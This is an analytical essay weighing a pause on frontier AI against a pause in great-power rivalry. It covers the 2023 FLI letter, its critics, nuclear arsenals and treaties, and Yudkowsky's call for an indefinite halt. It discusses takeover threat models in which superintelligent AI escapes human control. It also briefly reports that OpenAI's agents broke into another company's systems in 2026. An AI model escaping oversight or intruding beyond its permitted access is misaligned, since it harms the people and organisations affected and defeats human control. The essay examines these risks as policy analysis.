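# Pausing AI or pausing great-power rivalry: the six-month moratorium, its critics and the risk of nuclear war

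## Background: two dangers and the proposals they prompted

The debate over pausing artificial intelligence is about whether companies and governments should temporarily stop building AI systems more capable than those that already exist. It reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Some critics of the letter argue that the more urgent danger is great-power rivalry, the military, economic and technological contest among the strongest states, chiefly the United States, China and Russia. All three have nuclear weapons, and a war between them could wreck civilisation and AI research with it. These critics would pause the rivalry instead and let AI research continue.

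A government could in principle adopt both proposals, or neither. They compete because each side thinks the other's proposal would leave the larger danger in place.

### What a pause would stop

The AI systems at issue are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, developers feed it text, images or problems, and it produces a prediction or an answer. A procedure then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce that error. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The network first learns to predict the next piece of text, and developers later reward it for useful answers and completed tasks. The most capable general-purpose systems at a given time are called frontier AI.

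All this takes specialised chips, tens or hundreds of thousands of them for a frontier model, wired together to work on one job. The chips sit in data centres, which need cooling and a very large supply of electricity. Suppose that a laboratory runs 100,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The total is

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

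If each chip draws a little over a kilowatt, including cooling and networking, the site needs more than 100 megawatts throughout the run. These numbers are only illustrative, but a run of this size requires a large facility.

A pause is at least conceivable because regulators could ban training runs above a set amount of "training compute", the number of operations in a run. Inspectors could count chips, meter electricity and look for large buildings with large power lines. Few firms make the most advanced chips, so sales can be traced. Stopping a run is also technically easy, since the operator can save the parameters and resume later from the same point.

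Researchers are harder to count than chips, and their ideas are harder still. Better methods extract the same capability from less computation, so a fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive over time. Developers also get more out of a finished model by giving it tools or more time to work on each question. A rule against large training runs would therefore slow AI progress but not stop it. Inspectors also can't tell what chips are for by counting them. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, whereas nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and has visible infrastructure.

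### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Much of the argument is about systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Kreps and colleagues did not impose a definition on the contributors to their collection, but found that most definitions describe a system that does valuable tasks at or above human level, over a general range, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some people expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because a system that matched human AI researchers could help to build its successor. Others expect a longer gap, since experiments would still need chips and time.

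An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt. With AI, the usual worry is a superintelligent system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that nobody can correct or switch off. AI could also lead to disaster in more ordinary ways. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the RAND collection, argues that hurried development encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, which could lead to catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

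The systems of late 2026 are far more capable than those the 2023 letter described. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4, the letter's yardstick, about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that humans can solve completely. The best frontier score was 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7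 per cent. The foundation added that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. That caution seems right, because both tests use tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, which a lot of human work lacks.

### How nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. In theory, a government that expects to lose its cities in retaliation will not attack. But the threat is weak unless the weapons would survive long enough to carry it out. If a state kept all its missiles in one field, a rival would be tempted in a crisis to destroy them in one strike, and the owner, knowing this, would be tempted to fire first. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It weakens both temptations because, when two states have it, each can ruin the other no matter who fires first.

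States protect their second strike by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks, spreading them over many hardened silos, or building warning systems that would let them launch before incoming warheads land. China is now doing all of these. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that China for decades kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime and still stores the vast majority that way. They also report that the US Department of Defense believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields and begun near-continuous submarine patrols. The department says Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes.

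Kristensen and Korda interpret the warning system and the new deployments as an effort to strengthen China's second strike, which should be stabilising under the theory just described. But American advocates of nuclear weapons cite China's deployments as a reason to put more warheads on US launchers, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

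Missile defence can also alarm a rival if it looks capable of stopping the few missiles the rival would have left after a first strike, even if it could not stop a full attack. The planned American shield, the Golden Dome, would include interceptors in space. The yearbook summary by SIPRI (2026) records concerns that the system would be unreliable but could still undermine strategic stability.

Deterrence also requires leaders to have accurate information and a little time, but launching on warning leaves them only minutes. Russia and the United States rely on two independent methods of detection to confirm an attack before they authorise a retaliatory launch. This guards against false alarms but not against bad judgement. Matt Korda warns in the SIPRI release that leaders in increasingly authoritarian systems may not receive accurate data in a crisis, or act rationally on it. The fighting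 between India and Pakistan in May 2025 can be read as evidence for or against deterrence. Nuclear weapons did not prevent it, though fear of them may well have kept it short. India attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and then both governments took steps to avoid escalation.

### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

Governments keep the details of their arsenals secret, so outside researchers estimate them from official statements, satellite images and the amount of plutonium and enriched uranium that each state has probably made. Kristensen and Korda give these figures for January 2026:

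| State | Deployed | In storage | Retired, awaiting dismantling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| All nine nuclear-armed states | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them worldwide are on high alert, nearly all Russian or American.

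Some of these numbers are less certain than they look. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia's usable stockpile, excluding retired warheads, was about 4,600, but Kristensen and Korda think it is closer to 4,400. They based their figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads partly on private remarks by American officials.

The world total of nuclear warheads fell slightly during 2025, but only because Russia and the United States kept dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose by roughly 130, though much of that increase reflects a new estimate of Russia's holdings, not new weapons. China's growth is clearer, from about 600 warheads to 620 in the year, and SIPRI judges that no other country is expanding its arsenal faster. Even a Chinese arsenal of 1,000 in 2030 would be only about a quarter the size of the present Russian or American stockpile, so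 any truce among the three would start from very unequal positions.

No treaty now in force limits how many nuclear weapons these three states may hold. The last one, New START between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally. Those limits were 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), on-site inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The treaty's expiry ended a series of US–Russian agreements that began with SALT I in 1972.

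Other nuclear agreements remain, and they restrict testing, placement and spread:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a bargain in which other states forgo nuclear weapons while the recognised nuclear powers move towards disarmament. It has 191 parties by the count in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), including North Korea, whose withdrawal remains in legal dispute. In May 2026 its review conference closed without an agreed outcome document, the third in a row to do so.
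- The Partial Test-Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban the rest, but has never entered into force.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the ocean floor, and regional treaties establish nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia.
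- The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons outlaws the weapons altogether for its members, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) dates its entry into force to 22 January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

The United States and Russia also still have agreements from 1988 and 1989 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches and major strategic exercises. When New START lapsed, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda stressed these agreements to Rai of *The Independent*, saying that the two countries had lost their numerical caps but were not "going back to zero".

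Limited diplomacy has restarted. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The same article notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which it treats as a small sign of movement. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, is more sceptical. His editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, and that no arms-control negotiations with Russia or China are under way.

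### State risk, step risk and the four positions

The two dangers relate to time in different ways. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. For example, the longer a family lives in a house with faulty wiring, the more likely they are to have a fire. A step risk comes once, during a transition. A patient having surgery under general anaesthetic faces the danger on the day of the operation. Postponing the surgery for a month does not make the anaesthetic itself more dangerous, and may make it safer if the surgeon uses the month to prepare.

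Nuclear war looks mostly like a state risk, since some chance of it recurs every year that rival states keep weapons aimed at each other. The first deployment of a superintelligence looks mostly like a step risk. A pause therefore gives humanity time to prepare for the step, but leaves it exposed to the state risk during that time. The distinction is imperfect, because existing AI creates ongoing dangers and the race towards AGI might itself raise the yearly chance of war.

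People who weigh these dangers differently hold four positions. Supporters of a pause would halt frontier training for a limited period so that safety research and regulation can catch up. Advocates of a longer stop would continue the halt until there is good reason to think that humans can control superintelligence, however long that takes. Supporters of a truce would have the great powers suspend their rivalry instead, while AI research continues. Others would maintain or increase the pace of AI development because they fear a rival's lead, or a long and uncertain approach to AGI, more than they fear haste.

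## The call for a six-month pause on advanced AI

The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several advocacy groups. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

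### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not define "powerful", as Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's total, so FLI's April policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), relied on an outside estimate that gave GPT-4 about eight times the compute of the next closest model. Without OpenAI's cooperation, a regulator would have had to guess at a threshold.

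The length of the pause is also unclear, because six months was a minimum. FLI wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with more confidence required for more powerful systems. In the April paper, FLI described its request as a pause until laboratories have protocols that ensure their systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could take far longer than six months.

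The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, since a laboratory that stopped alone would lose ground to the others. If the laboratories could not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. FLI did not explain in the letter how anyone would check compliance. Under the partial solution in the April paper, governments would monitor computing at data centres, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs.

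During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. Developers would also help governments set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, label synthetic media and assign liability for harm.

Under FLI's proposal, AI research in general could continue, and products already on the market could stay in use. FLI said that its request affected only a very small number of developers. It wanted them to spend the pause making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more robust.

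As precedents, FLI listed human cloning, changes to human DNA that children would inherit, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. These are odd models for a temporary pause, because many countries still ban the first two and nobody hopes to resume the last. The FAQ gives a better example, the voluntary halt in the 1970s to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, scientists agreed on rules under which most of the work could resume. This shows that researchers can pause their work and later restart it, but the biologists were a fairly small community, mostly in universities, and they weren't racing to sell products to hundreds of millions of people.

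### The policy paper of April 2023

FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause* on 12 April, with seven recommendations that governments could adopt whether or not the laboratories stopped:

- Independent auditors would test general-purpose systems for dangers such as use in weapons, and developers would need a certificate before release.
- Developers would have to complete a risk assessment before they could use very large amounts of computing power. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to know who their customers were.
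- Each country would set up an AI agency that could demand impact assessments and enforce its findings.
- Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
- Developers would put a hidden mark in each model so that they could trace leaks. Someone had leaked Meta's LLaMA model the month before, and Meta could not establish who.
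- Governments would spend much more on safety research. FLI cited an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers worldwide, in a field that had attracted nearly $100 billion of private investment in 2022.
- New standards would help people to tell real content from synthetic content, and companies would have to disclose when a customer was talking to a machine.

None of this strictly requires a pause. But FLI argued that a pause would keep AI systems from advancing while legislators worked, so that auditors could finish designing tests for a known class of systems before a more capable class arrived.

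### The argument at its strongest

FLI did not lay out its case as a formal argument, but it can be put as follows:

1. AI systems more capable than today's could do enormous and irreversible harm, and humans might lose control of them.
2. Nobody, including the developers, can reliably predict what such systems will do or control them, and no outside body has the power to check.
3. Competition pushes laboratories to build them anyway. Even a cautious laboratory loses its position if it slows down alone.
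4. If all the leading laboratories stop together, none loses its position, and researchers and governments gain time to build the missing safeguards.
5. Such a pause costs little, because the public keeps the systems it has and developers can resume later.
6. When a mistake could be irreversible and delay is cheap, people should wait until they have good grounds for confidence.
7. Therefore the laboratories should pause together, in a way that others can check, and governments should compel them if they refuse.

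FLI also argued that society should decide whether to automate most jobs or build minds that might replace humans, and that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

The third premise had good support in 2023. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quote Microsoft's chief executive announcing that "a race starts today". OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of training compute. FLI replied in the letter that this point had come.

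FLI supported the first premise with a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts. Nearly half of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance of advanced AI having extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction. The survey shows that the worry was common among experts, but it is much weaker evidence of the size of the risk, since nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth and fifth premises. A pause helps only if the extra time produces safeguards, and it does little harm only if no other danger grows in the meantime. Supporters of a truce between the great powers attack the fifth premise in particular, because the risk of nuclear war would continue during the pause.

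### Who signed, and what followed

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered its launch. FLI's count reached 27,565 by 5 May and passed 30,000 within a year. The signatories included Bengio and Russell, the technology executives Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three DeepMind researchers signed, but FLI's list of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

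PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that when the letter launched, pranksters added false names, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, before FLI began verifying each new signatory. It also reports that the Musk Foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, making the foundation the institute's largest listed donor. The donation gave critics a reason to ask whose interests a pause would serve, but it doesn't affect whether the letter's premises are true.

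Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If so, a six-month pause might have disrupted the leading laboratory's work little, which makes the proposal seem less burdensome but also less useful.

In May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The heads of two leading laboratories thus endorsed something close to FLI's first premise, but the statement did not commit them to stop anything.

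No laboratory paused in response to the letter. After six months, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained in a press release from the Future of Life Institute (2023) that the companies would not say when or how they might slow down. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that if anything they had sped up. (OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some work in 2026, after incidents involving their own models.)

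Max Tegmark, the physicist who was FLI's president, later told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, because many were anxious but feared that others would call them Luddites. He thought the letter was an overwhelming success by that measure, citing hearings in the US Senate and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

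Tegmark's explanation deserves some suspicion because he gave it after the call had failed, and the call was for an *immediate* pause. But Struckman and Kupiec found similar motives among early signatories within two months of the letter's publication. They emailed 143 people, received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most wanted the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, and the paper was coursework without peer review. I'd still give it more weight than Tegmark's recollection, because the signatories spoke while the outcome was still open.

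The letter's effect on policy is harder to judge. Aguirre lists the European Union's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and an executive order by President Biden that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The letter cannot have prompted the AI Act, because FLI was already citing a draft of it in April 2023. FLI also claims, in *Developing possible AI rules for the US*, that several proposals in Congress reflect its policy paper. The letter very probably made the subject easier for politicians to raise, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT would have forced some of this discussion anyway.

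### Does a pause distract from present harms?

Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first reference is a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a joint statement on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), the four argued that FLI had drawn attention to imaginary digital minds and away from what companies were already doing. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also argued that talk of powerful minds misplaces responsibility, because it makes software look like an agent when the people who build and deploy it are accountable.

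In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres blames longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, for promoting AGI as humanity's saviour and persuading billionaires to fund it. Torres argues that longtermists are now alarmed by a race they helped to start.

FLI replied that the two sets of concerns are compatible. It acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and damage to the environment, and pointed to its work on European AI law and autonomous weapons. FLI and its critics both wanted ways to identify synthetic media and wanted companies to answer for the harm their systems cause. The signatories were also less preoccupied with extinction than the critics assumed. Most of those who responded to Struckman and Kupiec did not expect the apocalyptic scenario, and their worries included lost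 jobs, manipulation and concentrated power.

I think the critics are right about the remedy and only partly right about the risk. A pause on training larger models would leave every existing product in use, so it would not by itself end any of the harms that DAIR listed. Neither side offered much evidence on whether alarm about future AI reduces action on present harms. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender was still making the objection that year and described the companies' warnings as part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power. It is harder to call claims about capability unsubstantiated than it was in 2023, because models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Those results do not show that the models have minds, but the case for a pause never depended on that.

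### Is six months long enough?

FLI conceded in the FAQ that coordination on governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and in the April paper that its recommendations might not be fully achievable in that time. It argued that even a short pause would build political will and let governments lay foundations.

That answer is reasonable for institutions. For safety research, it depends on how much protection a month of work provides, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses one set of assumptions to model a laboratory that starts with AI able to automate all of software engineering and advances to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In the model, regulators cap the chance of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, at about 1 per cent a month.

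Without new safety knowledge, the final system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap would take about 5.8 halvings. In Gan's scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety, so reaching the cap would take at least 17.2 months. Six months at that rate would allow about two halvings, leaving the risk at about 14 times the cap.

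Gan based the scenario on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on data, and it describes AI at a much later stage than in 2023. If research is twice as productive as he assumes, the minimum falls to under nine months, and if it is half as productive, it rises to nearly three years. The model therefore can't be used to decide how long a pause should last, but it does show why a date chosen in advance is a poor substitute for testing whether the safety work has succeeded.

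### Does safety research need stronger models?

Some opponents think a pause would slow safety research. Researchers improve a system by watching it fail, changing something and trying again. If they can study nothing stronger than GPT-4, they may become very good at fixing its problems while the important ones appear only in its successors. These critics point to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no general-purpose system to examine and produced a lot of theory that proved of little use. Many methods that make models safer, such as training them on human judgements of their answers, also make them more useful, so it is hard to stop work on capabilities without hindering work on safety.

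Supporters of a pause can reply that in 2023 researchers still had a lot to learn from GPT-4, enough to occupy them for six months without a stronger model. Nobody understood its internal workings well enough to explain most of what it did. The critics' argument is stronger against a pause of many years, because by then the remaining problems might well be ones that the available models don't have.

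The argument also bears on *when* to pause. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, partly because the models can help with it. Gan shows that this favours waiting, but that waiting also leaves the earlier systems less protected. A six-month pause in 2023 would have been spent studying models that could do only a few minutes' worth of skilled work. With hindsight, I think a pause of that length would produce more safety research now. The counterargument is that a pause in 2023 could have established the habit of pausing and the institutions for it before so much money depended on continuing.

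### Unused chips and the arithmetic of six months

Another objection is that a pause would only store up progress. Chip makers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep developing better methods while the rules held training runs at the old limit. When the pause ended, a laboratory could use all the accumulated computing power at once, a problem researchers call a compute overhang. AI might then improve in one large jump instead of several modest steps that people could study one at a time.

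The size of the effect depends on growth rates. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows in six months by a factor of 2^(6/*d*):

| Assumed trend | Doublings in six months | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Length of task doubles every 207 days, as METR reported in 2025 | 0.9 | 1.8 times |
| Training compute grows fivefold a year | 1.2 | 2.2 times |
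| Training compute doubles every 6 months, the long-run rate that Gan cites | 1.0 | 2 times |

On the fastest of these trends, six months of normal progress would lengthen the tasks a model can do from one hour to nearly three. The faster rate fits recent history better. METR's estimates for GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview are about eight doublings apart over roughly three years, or one doubling every four and a half months. A six-month pause in 2023 would have postponed little more than one of those doublings.

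The task figures describe the progress that a complete stop would delay. A pause on large training runs alone would delay less, since other sources of progress would remain. The figures also don't measure danger, because a doubling that lets AI do most AI research could matter far more than a doubling from two minutes to four.

The compute figures overstate the jump when the pause ends. They depend on companies buying chips at the same rate while forbidden to use them for larger runs, and on engineers making a run twice as large work at the first attempt. Performance also rises much more slowly than compute. If a model's prediction error were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, an illustrative value, 2.2 times as much compute would reduce the error by about 4 per cent. Small reductions in error can produce new abilities, but I expect the overhang after six months would be about the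 size of one ordinary step between models. After several years it would be far larger.

Regulators could also spread the jump out by raising the limit gradually. Gan models a useful version of this. Suppose that a laboratory normally uses half its compute to make models more capable, and its total compute doubles every six months. After a six-month pause, it could follow its original path, six months late, with only a quarter of its compute, which leaves another quarter free for safety research. But someone would have to stop the laboratory from using the chips it accumulated during the pause to catch up, and critics doubt that politicians would design such a schedule carefully or keep to it under pressure.

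The pressure would grow with time. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to about 5.7 months once both sides have kept it for two years. Inspectors would therefore have less and less time to discover a violation. The model still gives a two-year pause a 6.7 per cent chance of global catastrophe, against 80 per cent for a race. Both percentages depend on assumed risks, so the falling catch-up time is the more useful result.

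### Would less careful developers take the lead?

If only some laboratories or countries paused, work could move to the others. Researchers who cared least about safety would have the strongest reason to leave, companies could rent chips abroad, and governments outside the agreement could recruit skilled researchers. The most advanced AI would then be developed by people who had already rejected caution. The most common version of this objection is that China would not stop.

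FLI answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up and that nobody wins by developing a system they can't control. The AI Futures Project's more recent estimate, which Gan uses, supports the claim about timing. By that estimate, if the leading country stopped advancing its most capable AI, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up, so a one-sided six-month pause would use up about half of the lead.

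This reply is in tension with FLI's answer about safety research. Rivals are fairly unlikely to catch up during a short pause, and the overhang it leaves is modest, but it doesn't give researchers or governments enough time. Extending it to 17 months, the minimum in Gan's scenario, would let the rival take the lead. Any pause long enough for the research therefore requires all key actors to take part, as the letter demanded, but FLI had no way to secure this in 2023.

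### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Opponents also worry that the pause would never end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became a complete phase-out. A pause on AI would attract supporters with other reasons to keep it, such as workers who feared for their jobs. The overhang would grow every year, making it look more dangerous to lift the ban. The cost of training a given system would also fall, so governments would have to watch smaller groups of people with cheaper equipment. Some critics conclude that a pause of decades would require something close to a worldwide police state.

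FLI's wording unnecessarily strengthens this objection. If laboratories must first prove that their systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody knows how to prove that a capable AI is not hiding its intentions, the condition may never be met. Supporters could reduce the risk by setting a fixed expiry date, so that a legislature would have to vote to continue the pause, and by specifying tests that would end it early. Past pauses don't show how well this would work, because the one on recombinant DNA ended within a few years and the German one never ended. The fear of a police state applies to a ban lasting decades, not to six months of restraint by a few companies whose data centres are easy to find.

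Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, declined to sign FLI's letter and argued in TIME that a six-month pause was far too little.

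## Calls for a longer stop, 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky's article appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed, but he thought FLI had understated the danger.

### Why Yudkowsky thought six months far too little

FLI had warned about AI that competes with humans, but Yudkowsky was worried about AI smarter than any human, which he thought a laboratory might build without noticing. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built such a system under present conditions. He argued that developers do not know how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI that doesn't care about them would still have uses for the atoms in their bodies. He did not expect it to stay inside computers either. Some laboratories will make proteins from emailed DNA sequences, so he thought an AI with only an internet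 connection could start to build things in the physical world. He compared humans opposing it to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program.

More than 60 years passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or 30 years, compared with the six-month pause FLI proposed. He also thought researchers would have to succeed on the first critical attempt, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from the failure, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. He saw no plan for getting it right. OpenAI intended to have future AI systems do the safety research, and DeepMind, by his account, had no plan at all.

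The 30-year figure is more an analogy than an estimate, because how long a field takes to build something is weak evidence of how long it will take to make it safe. The argument about the first attempt is stronger, but it depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and people were able to investigate and change their methods afterwards. If people keep surviving AI's failures, they can learn from them. Yudkowsky's side can answer that an AI too weak to defeat humans will behave differently from one that could, so fixing the weak one proves little about the strong one, and no experiment can settle this without building the strong one.

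Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He gave no condition for ending it. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train models. They would also track every GPU sold and cap the computing power used in any training run, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, the cap would have to halve every year to keep capability constant, and after five years it would be one thirty-second of its original level.

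### Putting AI above nuclear war

The most notorious passage is about countries that stay outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should say openly that stopping AI from causing extinction is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to stop large training runs.

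A little arithmetic shows where this comes from. Let *p* be the chance that the rogue data centre would produce an AI that kills everyone, and *q* the chance that bombing it would start a nuclear war. Suppose that the war would kill 2 billion of the world's roughly 8 billion people, and that the strike would certainly prevent the AI. The strike then saves lives on average if

8*p* > 2*q*, or *q* < 4*p*.

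Yudkowsky put *p* close to 1, so for him the condition holds whatever *q* is. Someone who puts *p* at 1 per cent should support the strike only if the chance of nuclear war is below 4 per cent. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent strengthens the case for a strike. The case is weaker if the owner can rebuild the data centre, because the strike then only delays the danger. Supporters of a truce between the great powers consider nuclear war the greater danger, and most of their disagreement with Yudkowsky is about *p*.

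Some readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and others claimed that he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered both charges in notes on 30 and 31 March. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force and that anyone who proposes a law or treaty should be honest about this, but that lawful force by states is different from what people ordinarily mean by violence. He also said that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should carry out a conventional strike even if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He argued that they should announce this well in advance, because a government that expected them to back down might blunder into war.

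He conceded that international agreements usually bind only their signatories, and that an alliance willing to strike an outsider would be extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

Yudkowsky is right about what he wrote, but the correction doesn't answer the more serious objection. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1981, so Osirak is poor evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would respond to an attack on something it considered vital. Clear threats can also make a crisis worse. If the allies had publicly promised to bomb the data centre and Russia had publicly promised to retaliate, neither could back down without breaking its word.

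The plan also needs far more cooperation than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky wanted governments not to frame anything as a conflict between national interests and wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, but he did not expect any of this to happen.

### From a date to a condition

Later proposals left out the airstrikes but still had no end date. PauseAI, an international campaign group, wanted developers to train nothing stronger than GPT-4 until people had learned how to make such systems safe and "keep them under democratic control" (PauseAI, 2024). By February 2025 the group had dropped the comparison with GPT-4 and asked instead for a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems", with the same condition for lifting it (PauseAI, 2025). The change was sensible, since several developers had by then surpassed GPT-4.

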